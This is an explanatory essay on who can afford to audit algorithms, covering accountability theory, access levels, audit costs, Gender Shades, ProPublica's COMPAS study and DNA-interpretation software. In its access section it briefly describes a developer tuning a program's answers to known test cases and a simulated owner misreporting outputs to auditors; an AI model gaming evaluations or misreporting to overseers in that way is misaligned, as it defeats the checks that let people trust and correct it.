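# Who can afford to scrutinize an algorithm and why that shapes accountability

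## What it means to examine an algorithm and hold its owner to account

Companies and public agencies use algorithms to rank job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, choose what people see on social media and, more recently, answer questions and write software. An algorithm audit is a systematic examination of how such a program behaves, or how its makers built it, to check a claim or find a harm. Examiners, the people who carry out audits, include academics, journalists, expert witnesses, consultants and regulators. The owner is the company or agency that holds the algorithm and controls who may look at it.

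Examining an algorithm borrows from two older practices. Financial auditors check a company's books against common standards. Social scientists run audit studies, in which they send out invented cases and record the responses. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, cite a forerunner from 2004. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. The researchers didn't need the employers' permission, because anyone may answer an advertisement. A program on a company's own servers is harder to reach, and an examiner needs money, time and sometimes a lawyer to get access.

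### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which often means little more than good conduct, and most writers on algorithms have since adopted it. For an algorithm, the actor is the owner, and the forum might be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist.

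There is less agreement about who else belongs to the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that people harmed by blameworthy action almost always have standing to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harms.

Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, since no one in particular has to scrutinize it. The body that investigates also does not have to be the one that punishes. Bovens points out that audit offices can expose waste but usually have to leave it to parliament to press the minister. An examiner with no power over an algorithm's owner can therefore still be useful to a forum that has such power.

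Examiners are needed at the questioning step, because Bovens requires that the forum be able to challenge the adequacy of what the actor tells it. Suppose an employer says that its hiring program treats men and women alike. A court or regulator that cannot test this claim has only the employer's word to judge by. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a real case involving the US Federal Trade Commission, which often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period it had lost several court rulings, some in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, which partly explains the result.

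An audit also fails to hold a company to account if the company can ignore its findings. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with an 89-page report, in which the auditors harshly criticized its decisions on hate speech and voter suppression. Facebook was not obliged to make the changes they called for, and it said it would not make all of them.

### Who does the examining

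A common way to classify audits is by the auditor's relationship to the algorithm's owner. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) calls an audit first-party if the owner's staff conduct it, second-party if contractors do, and third-party if it is done by people who have no contract with the owner.

First-party examiners see the most. Under professional standards cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), internal auditors should have unrestricted access to data, systems and personnel. But companies seldom publish what these auditors find. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for dropping a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

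The standard disputes over second-party audits also involve hiring software. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. They read its code, tested the program on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results. Other researchers still objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading its auditor's report. In the best-known third-party audit, ProPublica, a group of investigative journalists, examined a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants.

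An adversarial audit is one that an outsider does without the owner's cooperation or against its wishes, while a cooperative audit has the owner's help. Whether the owner cooperates is separate from who pays the auditor. A regulator, for example, is independent of the company it inspects whether the company opens its files willingly or under threat of a fine. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* nonetheless treats "adversarial" and "third-party" as synonyms, and calls second-party audits "internal". Cen and Alur use "internal" only for the owner's staff and call a hired outsider "external". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "third-party" for auditors with deep access to an AI company's non-public information, which auditors now get through contracts with the company. The same firm doing the same work could therefore be a second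 party under one author's definition and a third party under another's.

Grading examiners by their independence avoids relying on labels such as "third-party." *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a scale that starts with self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, then by a separate organization that the owner pays, and finally by one that somebody else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. It places most so-called third-party algorithm audits in the grade where the owner pays. The newest commitments belong in the same grade. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House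 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

### What an examiner can see

A program that sorts job applications might read each résumé, compute a score between 0 and 1, and recommend an interview if the score passes a threshold.

With black-box access, an examiner can send in résumés and see the recommendations, and nothing else. That is enough to measure whether two groups fare differently. One common measure is the demographic parity gap:

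gap = | share of men recommended − share of women recommended |

If the program recommends 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with comparable résumés, the gap in recommendation rates is 0.10. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated examiners estimating this gap with different resources. Looking inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sending more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the examiner had enough computing power to use them. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

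Outputs are a poor guide to many of a program's flaws. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that nobody can try every possible input, so tests miss rare failures, and that a program can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Researchers also disagree about whether to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur hold that black-box results are sure to match the program's behavior in practice, unlike the behavior of human recruiters, who can act better while someone watches. That seems right only when the examiner queries the same program that real applicants face and the owner cannot recognize the test. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the program's answers to them and leave the flaw in place.

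Grey-box access lets an examiner see some of a program's internals, such as its scores. Without the scores, an examiner can't tell a rejected applicant who scored 0.49 from one who scored 0.05, or see whether women's scores cluster just below the threshold. Scores also help to catch a dishonest owner. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated an owner who, when asked about one case, reports the program's answer to a different one. They rated detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the examiner saw only yes-or-no answers, detection stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the amount of computing power. Seeing the raw score raised detection by 0.08 on average, and seeing the program's inner layers raised it by about 0.11 more. These were toy programs with five input features, and an average near 0.7 would not convince a court. Still, the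 limit on yes-or-no answers is hard to avoid, because they contain no sign of which résumé they belong to.

White-box access lets an examiner see a program's internals, including its source code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. By reading the hiring program's code, an examiner could learn which parts of a résumé count, in what order the steps run and where the threshold is set. The code alone does not determine how the program behaves, because two programs with identical code and different weights can rank the same people differently. An examiner who also has the weights can run a copy of the program, trace which words change the score, and retrain the copy to look for dormant behavior. Few outsiders get this much access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes that most audits of online platforms infer behavior from outputs.

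The training data might be ten years of the employer's hiring decisions. An examiner could check whether few of them involved women, or whether managers marked women down. Either pattern would be grounds for suspicion, but it cannot prove what the finished program does, since the same data can produce many different programs.

Of these materials, only internal records (design documents, test results, emails) bear directly on what the owner knew and chose. They can show whether someone measured the gap before launch and who decided that it was acceptable. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot reveal intentions. *Accountability Capture* (2025) links such records back to Bovens, because an owner draws on them when it gives its account to a forum.

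These terms also vary between papers. Casper and colleagues class source code, training data and internal records separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, but usually not training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and instructions of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. A reader therefore can't tell from the term "white-box access" alone what an examiner saw.

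### The six things an examiner needs

Access is one of six things that an examiner has to obtain, and different parties control each.

- Access to the algorithm. The owner grants or refuses it, unless the program is open to the public or a court or regulator compels disclosure.
- Expertise. Universities, consultancies and the owners themselves employ the people who have it, and an employer can forbid them to take part or to talk. In 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, counted only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms.
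- Test data. The owner usually holds the best records, though agencies, courts and affected people can sometimes supply others. *Access Denied* (2025) describes two extremes: researchers who audited a US immigration agency's risk score got individual records through court orders, while the Dutch human rights institute, investigating an algorithm that flagged childcare-benefit fraud, worked only from tables of right and wrong decisions by gender.
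- Computing power. Whoever pays the bill decides this, whether a university, a funder or an AI company that gives selected researchers free use of its model.
- Time. The owner sets the window when it offers access before a release, and a judge sets it in a lawsuit. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report.
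- Legal protection. Legislatures and courts can give it, and an owner can promise not to sue or to ban accounts, an arrangement known as a safe harbor. US researchers long feared prosecution for breaking a website's terms of service, until a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the computer-fraud statute does not make that alone a crime on consumer websites.

Some of these can replace others. An examiner measuring the gap between men and women can make up for missing access with more queries, but in the simulation no number of queries exposed the dishonest owner. The prices of all six determine which audits anyone can afford.

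### Trade secrets

Owners who refuse access most often say that the algorithm is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its holder takes reasonable care to keep secret. A recipe, a customer list or the weights of a hiring program can qualify. The law forbids others to steal the information or to pass it on in breach of a promise, but it does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently or by taking apart a product it lawfully bought. A patent gives stronger protection against such rivals, but the inventor must publish the invention and loses the exclusive right after about twenty years.

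The usual justification for trade secret protection is that people invest less in making something if a departing employee can take it to a competitor. Protection also makes it easier for a company to share information with its suppliers and staff, because the company can sue over a leak.

Algorithm owners have good reason to worry that scrutiny will expose their secrets to competitors. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable information about a commercial AI product, and say that an examiner with enough queries could in theory rebuild a model from its answers alone. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Owners also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to competition or profit. Applicants who knew exactly which words raise their score would add those words, and the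 training data may contain other people's private details.

Companies can still let outsiders examine an algorithm. As Brundage and colleagues point out, they regularly show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms. But the law makes nondisclosure the default. The section on risk assessments in California's consumer privacy act does not require a business to "divulge trade secrets", and in court the holder of a trade secret can often refuse to disclose it unless the other side shows need.

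How much an owner's refusal to disclose information hurts the examiner depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur describe this in statistical terms. Suppose a rule caps the gap between men and women at 0.05. If the law presumes that the owner complies, the examiner must gather enough evidence to show a larger gap, and the owner can make that harder, without penalty, by disclosing nothing. If the law presumes a violation, the owner must produce the evidence and loses the case by withholding it. Presuming a violation would shift much of the expense of an audit to owners, including those whose programs are fair.

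## What an audit costs, who gains from one, and which audits get done

Whoever might pay for an audit will compare its cost with what they stand to gain. A simple model of that decision needs four quantities: the cost of the audit, C; the chance that it produces a usable finding, q; the examiner's own gain from such a finding, G; and the total harm that the finding would put right, H. The examiner goes ahead only if

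q × G > C

while society as a whole would want the audit if

q × H > C

The two conditions come apart when the examiner's gain is much smaller than the harm, or much larger.

In a hypothetical case, a pricing algorithm overcharges 10,000 people by $500 each. An audit would cost $200,000 and have a 30 percent chance of producing evidence good enough to get the money back. Each victim's expected gain is 0.3 × $500 = $150, so no victim would pay for the audit alone. Their combined expected gain is $1.5 million, more than seven times the cost, and splitting the bill equally would cost each of them only $20. But they would first have to suspect the overcharge, which the audit is supposed to establish, and then find one another. Each victim also does better by letting the others pay, because a refund order would probably cover everyone.

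A competitor that would win $50 million in business if the audit succeeded has an expected gain of $15 million, and it would go ahead even if the chance of success were only 1 in 200. An audit breaks even when the stake equals the cost divided by the chance of success, which is about $667,000 at the 30% chance used here. A party with more than that at stake will act alone, and everyone else will wait.

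But the competitor is a poor substitute for the victims. It looks for evidence that helps its business, and it may settle privately and keep its findings secret. It would also pay for some audits that society is better off without. If the total harm were only $100,000, the audit would be worth $30,000 to society and cost $200,000, but the competitor would still want it because most of its gain is money taken from the owner. The second condition also leaves out the owner's costs, such as staff time and the risk of a leak. In the original example, the audit stops being worthwhile for society once those costs pass $1.3 million.

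The model leaves out a lot. For example, spending more usually raises the chance of a finding, and a finding rarely undoes all of the harm. The gain can also be nonmonetary, such as a publication for an academic or a story for a journalist. But if G can include anything, the model can explain any audit after the fact. It is useful only for predicting that harms will go unexamined if they are small for each person and expensive to detect, unless somebody gets something else out of finding them.

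### The price of precision

A large part of an audit's cost depends on how small a difference the examiner wants to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb from drug trials that works for any comparison of two rates:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases needed in each group, p is the average of the two groups' rates, and d is the gap between them. With that many cases, an examiner has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of size d, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no gap.

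The 16 comes from a short calculation. By convention, an examiner reports a gap if the measured difference is more than about two standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For the measured difference to pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.84 in all. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting d equal to 2.84 times this and solving for n gives a coefficient of 2 × 2.84², or about 16.

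The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as big takes four times as many cases. Suppose a hiring program recommends about 30 percent of applicants, and an examiner wants to compare the rates for men and women. The table shows what the test would cost at two illustrative prices, one cent per case for a quick answer from a simple program and five dollars per case for a long task done by an AI model.

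| Gap to detect | Cases per group | Runs in total | At $0.01 a run | At $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,344 | 2,688 | $27 | $13,440 |
| 1 point | 33,600 | 67,200 | $672 | $336,000 |

At a cent a run, almost anyone could afford the tests. At five dollars a run, finding a one-point gap costs more than the whole audit in the overcharging example. A stricter standard of proof raises the cost further. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of detection, Lehr's coefficient rises from 16 to 36, and the most expensive test in the table costs $756,000.

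Accuracy gaps of a few percentage points occur in practice. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested how accurately GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, could identify people's professions from their biographies. The model's accuracy differed between groups by about 2 to 4.5 percentage points.

Comparing more groups also raises the cost of an audit, because each group needs its own sample. An examiner who crosses two genders with four ethnic groups has eight groups to compare, and needs 10,752 cases to detect five-point gaps between them. If the cases are records of real people, there may not be enough of them. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of pymetrics, cited this as a difficulty in testing for bias against transgender and intersex applicants.

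An examiner can save some queries by choosing them carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* proposes a method that picks each batch of inputs based on the answers so far. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) proves a limit on such savings. For sufficiently flexible families of models, an examiner who makes fewer than a certain number of queries has, in the worst case, a more than one-in-eight chance of misjudging the gap by more than a chosen error ε. That number grows in proportion to 1/ε², the same square as in Lehr's rule, until it reaches a ceiling set by how flexible the models are. A particular audit may need fewer queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a lower bound for comparisons among several groups. Part of that bound grows only with 1/ε, but ε there means the share of comparisons that the examiner gets wrong.

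*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that in practice auditors have a limited budget of queries, which they agree with the platform beforehand. By Lehr's rule, the smallest gap that an examiner can reliably detect in the hiring example with 1,000 queries, or 500 per group, is about 8 points. An audit of that size would miss a 5-point gap more often than not. The owner may think 1,000 queries is generous, and the examiner may report in good faith that they found no significant gap.

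### Repeat players and one-time litigants

When the owner resists, the examiner's costs depend partly on how experienced the two sides are. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter's classic 1974 paper, divides the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. Divorcing spouses, injured drivers and criminal defendants are one-shotters, while insurance companies and prosecutors are repeat players. A one-shotter's claim is typically either so large that losing would be a disaster or, like that of the victim who lost $500, too small to be worth enforcing.

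Repeat players write the contracts, keep specialists on hand and spend little on starting each new case. They can accept some losses if their strategy works over the whole series of cases. They can also play for rules by settling the cases likely to set a bad precedent and fighting the ones likely to set a good one. A one-shotter has no reason to turn down a good settlement for the sake of future litigants. Galanter expects precedent to tilt toward repeat players over time. One of his examples is the US government, which appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could take to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of its appeals.

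Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, describe Galanter's article as perhaps the most influential ever published in its field. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (1999) summarizes studies of US courts that support his main claim: governments did better than businesses, and businesses did better than individuals. But governments and companies may simply bring stronger cases, so these studies don't settle how much of the advantage comes from experience. *A Classic at 25* raises a different objection, that success in court has relatively little to do with why the wealthy do well in life. The same seems true of algorithms, insofar as most possible audits fall through long before anyone files a lawsuit.

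The owner of a widely used algorithm is a repeat player in Galanter's sense. It can reuse its lawyers, experts and arguments for secrecy from case to case, while a defendant or a rejected job applicant begins with none of these. It also has more at stake than the current case, because one public finding can support many later claims. In the overcharging example, the owner's expected loss from the audit is at least $1.5 million, so spending several hundred thousand dollars on obstructing the audit would make financial sense.

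Suppose the owner fights every request for documents, doubling the cost of the audit to $400,000 and halving the chance of success to 15 percent. The break-even stake rises from about $667,000 to $2.7 million. The audit is still worthwhile for the competitor with $50 million at stake, but an advocacy group that valued the finding at $1 million drops out. Such obstruction mostly removes the examiners with the least money.

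The owner can also make an audit cheaper for an examiner it likes. If free access and help from the owner's engineers cut the cost to $20,000, the break-even stake falls to about $67,000. An owner can do this by giving selected researchers API credits (prepaid use of a model through its programming interface) or even by paying for the audit. It may have good motives, since researchers it already trusts are less likely to leak secrets, but it still influences who examines it without having to forbid anyone.

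Galanter mentions that some one-shotters have an advantage because they don't expect to deal with the opponent again and so needn't fear reprisals. Similarly, a researcher who will never need the company's data has less to lose by publishing whatever the evidence supports than one whose next three papers depend on that data.

### What auditors say about cost and access

The most direct evidence about these barriers comes from *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a field scan that identified 438 people at 189 organizations who carried out algorithm audits or did closely related work. Of these, 152 answered a survey and 56 said they had taken part in an audit. The auditors ranked owners' unwillingness to have an audit and the cost of conducting one as the two biggest barriers. Five of the ten people interviewed also mentioned cost.

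Several interviewees attributed the owners' unwillingness to fear of liability. One internal audit lead said companies reason that "if we do, we're going to find a problem", and that they would then have to fix it. These owners lose by finding a problem, so the model predicts that they won't look, even when an audit costs little and they have full access.

None of the auditors working inside a company said they lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 58 percent of contractors and 50 percent of independent auditors. The survey reached only 16 contractors and 11 independents, so the contrast with insiders is more informative than the difference between contractors and independents.

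Only 7 percent of auditors used a standardized framework and set of tools, which suggests that most pay to build something new for each job and don't have the low start-up costs of a repeat player. Also, 80 percent had recommended changes that the owner never made. If "usable" means that a finding leads to a repair, the chance of success is lower than the chance of discovering a flaw.

The survey probably understates the importance of cost, because it reached people already working in the field. Someone who gave up on an audit for lack of money was unlikely to be among them. Most responses also came from the United States, with only one each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America.

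A law can require audits even when an algorithm's owner is unwilling, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms may then take over the work and standardize it, with tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors. In their view, the law creates demand for audits without ensuring that the people who developed the methods will do the auditing.

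### Where published audits cluster

If what examiners gain determines which audits get done, published audits should follow those gains more closely than they follow harm. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. An earlier review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), found 62 audits of algorithms of all kinds. The 2024 review covers only systems that ordinary people can use directly, so it leaves out systems such as facial recognition used by the police. Researchers almost anywhere can reach the platforms it covers, so differences in access can't easily explain why they study some countries and languages so much more than others.

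The United States was a focus of 100 of the 176 audits. Germany was second, with 24. English-language content featured in 132 audits, Mandarin Chinese content in five, and content in Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers, in none. Ninety-six papers had at least one author at a US institution, and 32 had at least one at a German institution.

The choice of platform was just as uneven. Google Search appeared in 67 audits and YouTube in 31, while TikTok appeared in five and Instagram in only one or two. The only audited platforms from outside the Western democracies were Baidu, Douyin, Alibaba and Yandex.

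Cost could explain part of this. The most common method, used in 87 of the 176 audits, was to collect a platform's results automatically without imitating any particular kind of user. This is easy with a search engine, which shows its results to anyone, but harder on Instagram, where an auditor usually needs an account and the results depend on that account's history. Only one audit examined code, that of news apps whose code was already public.

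Where researchers work doesn't fully explain which countries they study. Authors at Swiss institutions contributed to 15 papers, but none of the audits focused on Switzerland. Seven audits covered Russia, though none had an author at a Russian institution. Researchers may choose places that interest journal editors and other academics, which would fit the model. They may also stick to English because their tools and earlier studies are in English. Urman and colleagues document the skew but can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Their main search was also limited to English, though when they tried six other languages they found very few relevant papers and no empirical audits.

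Costs and incentives may also influence which topics get audited. Price discrimination, the harm closest to the overcharging example, was one of the first subjects researchers studied. It has received relatively little attention in recent years, while audits of information quality and harmful content have become common. Of the 38 audits that considered gender, 32 treated it as having two categories. This keeps the required sample small, which may be one reason for the choice, but the labels in existing data may matter just as much.

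### Gender Shades

In the two best-known audits in the field, examiners with no commercial stake in the result investigated companies that had not invited them. These cases count against any claim that only wealthy parties can examine an algorithm.

The first of these audits began when Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried several companies' face-analysis programs on a photograph of herself. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page, some failed to detect a face and others labeled her as male. She and Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Microsoft Research, set out to measure how common such errors were.

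About 80 to 86 percent of the people in existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection for *Gender Shades* (2018). They took official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from government websites in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin color. Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labeled the photographs, and a dermatologist determined the final skin types. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through gender-classification services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++) sold online. The table shows the percentage of faces that each service misclassified.

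| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

An error rate above a third is very poor, since random guessing would be wrong half the time. The overall figures don't show this, so a company could have advertised IBM's result as 88 percent accuracy.

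Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether the pattern arose because the African portraits were worse photographs. They analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were sharp, consistent and included many people of each skin type. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 23.8 and 36.0 percent.

Microsoft and IBM responded publicly that they were already improving their software. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up added Amazon, whose service misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, a smaller firm whose service misclassified 22.5 percent.

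This is unusually good evidence that an audit with no legal force can change products, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The companies named in the first audit could also have tuned their software to parliamentary portraits, since the test set was well known by then.

Amazon disputed the follow-up, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software. It also said that police customers used the product to recognize whose face it was, which is a different task from classifying a face by gender. The tasks do differ, but later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many of the recognition programs it tested also made more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

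### ProPublica and COMPAS

The second audit is ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, which studied COMPAS, a reoffending score that Northpointe sold. The reporters filed a public records request with the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and received the scores of people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They looked up those people's criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. The main analysis covered about 7,000 people.

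COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants with no new charge as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants with no new charge. It made the opposite error more often for white defendants. Of those who did face a new charge, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants.

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion. It replied that a score should mean the same thing for every defendant, and that COMPAS met this standard because Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. On this view, ProPublica's figures reflected a higher rearrest rate among the Black defendants in the data.

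Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. A program flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 25 people in B, of whom 15 reoffend. A flag is correct 60 percent of the time in both groups, which is the kind of fairness Northpointe had in mind. But the program wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (40 percent) and only 10 of the 70 in B (14 percent), which is the kind of unfairness ProPublica reported. Within months of the investigation, Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that this conflict is unavoidable for any imperfect score when the groups reoffend at different rates.

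The audit gave outsiders figures they could check and argue about, and Northpointe had to defend a particular definition of fairness in public, though the audit didn't settle whether COMPAS was fair. The auditors did this without access to the program itself. The defendant in *State v. Loomis*, whose sentencing judge had consulted a COMPAS score, could not find out how the program had calculated it.

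### Why these audits were affordable

*Gender Shades* got its outputs from services that anyone could buy, and ProPublica got its scores from a public agency in a state with strong open-records laws. Both could also find the right answers without the help of the systems' owners. *Gender Shades* labeled portraits that governments had already published, and ProPublica used court records. Most of the expense was the examiners' own time. At an illustrative cent per query, running 1,270 portraits through three services costs about $38.

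Gender Shades and ProPublica's audit also found very large gaps, which can be detected with small samples. By Lehr's rule, which is rough for samples this small, about 20 faces per group would have been enough to detect the difference between IBM's error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The test set had around 270 of the first group and 385 of the second. About 80 people per group would have been enough for ProPublica's main comparison. If a face-analysis service had instead misclassified 3 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, an auditor would have needed 3,900 faces from each, more than the six national parliaments used for the test set could have supplied.

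These two audits found large gaps in systems with visible outputs, the only kind they could have found, so they don't show that cheap audits are generally good enough. Outsiders usually can't query an employer's hiring program or request its records. A one-point gap in a program that screens millions of applicants could deny more people a job than a large gap in a program with few users, but detecting it would take 25 times as many cases as detecting a five-point gap.

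## Trade-secret claims against criminal defendants

A criminal defendant can have more at stake in an audit than almost anyone else, and usually has little money to pay for one. When prosecutors rely on a private company's software, the company may refuse to reveal how it works, and a judge must then decide whether the defense needs to know. Ram (2018), in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, found such refusals at every stage of the criminal process, involving phone-tracking devices, breath tests and the risk scores that judges consult at sentencing. Courts have discussed software that interprets DNA in the most detail.

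### How software interprets mixed DNA

A forensic laboratory copies DNA at a fixed set of places, called loci, and measures the lengths of the fragments. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at every locus, one from each parent. A good sample from one person therefore shows at most two lengths per locus, and an analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's.

Mixtures are harder to interpret, as a New Jersey appeals court explained in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Different people's alleles overlap, and the copying process creates false signals next to real ones. Very small samples can lose alleles ("drop-out") or pick up stray ones from contamination ("drop-in"). Analysts may not even be able to tell how many people contributed.

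Probabilistic genotyping software deals with this uncertainty by comparing two explanations of the same sample. It reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the DNA data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more likely if the suspect contributed than if he did not, which is different from odds of 1,000 to 1 that he contributed. If he and a million other men were equally likely to be the source before the test, the odds after it are still about 1,000 to 1 against him.

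The answer depends on assumptions that the programmer has to make. Suppose that a suspect has alleles 12 and 14 at some locus, and that a sample from one person shows only allele 12, which makes up 10 percent of the alleles in the population. If the suspect is the source, his allele 14 must have dropped out. Let d be the chance that any one copy of an allele drops out, and ignore contamination. Then

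LR = d(1 − d) / [0.01 × (1 − d²) + 0.18 × d(1 − d)]

The 0.01 is the share of people with two copies of allele 12, and the 0.18 is the share with one. If the program sets d at 1 percent, treating drop-out as rare, the ratio is 0.84 and the locus slightly favors the suspect. With d at 50 percent, the ratio is 4.8 and it counts against him. Programs multiply the ratios from different loci, so five loci like this one would give a combined ratio of about 0.4 under the first assumption and about 2,400 under the second. Real programs estimate drop-out from the data and model much else, but their developers face the same kind of choice.

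### Nine statistics for one sample

In 1977, police in Long Beach, California, found a 17-year-old girl murdered in her apartment. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, describes how a private laboratory tested the stored evidence in 2011 and found DNA from three people. The next year, the laboratory matched the main male profile to Martell Chubbs and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would match. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion.

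Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, later collected the results of other methods on the same sample. The table shows the figures from Perlin (2022), *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software*. They are base-10 logarithms, so each additional point is a tenfold increase.

| Method | Kind of statistic | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| mCPI | Inclusion | 4.00 |
| CPI | Inclusion | 9.68 |
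| LRmix | Likelihood ratio, alleles only | 9.73 |
| LabRetriever | Likelihood ratio, alleles only | 12.21 |
| LikeLTD (version 4) | Likelihood ratio, alleles only | 14.86 |
| STRmix | Likelihood ratio, with signal strength | 16.39 |
| EuroForMix | Likelihood ratio, with signal strength | 16.98 |
| LikeLTD (version 6) | Likelihood ratio, with signal strength | 18.08 |
| TrueAllele | Likelihood ratio, with signal strength | 18.21 |

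Perlin labels the whole column as likelihood ratios, but the CPI row is based on the combined probability of inclusion, and the mCPI row on a modified version of it. The combined probability of inclusion is the share of the population that an analyst could not rule out as contributors. It is the same for everyone who is not ruled out, however well their DNA fits the sample. The mCPI value of 4.00 corresponds to the first laboratory's 1 in 10,000.

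The true likelihood ratios still differ by a factor of about 300 million. Much of this difference comes from how much of the data each program uses. LRmix and LabRetriever use only the list of alleles that appear, while TrueAllele and STRmix also use the strength of each signal, which helps separate a major contributor from a minor one. The four programs that use signal strength differ by a factor of only 66.

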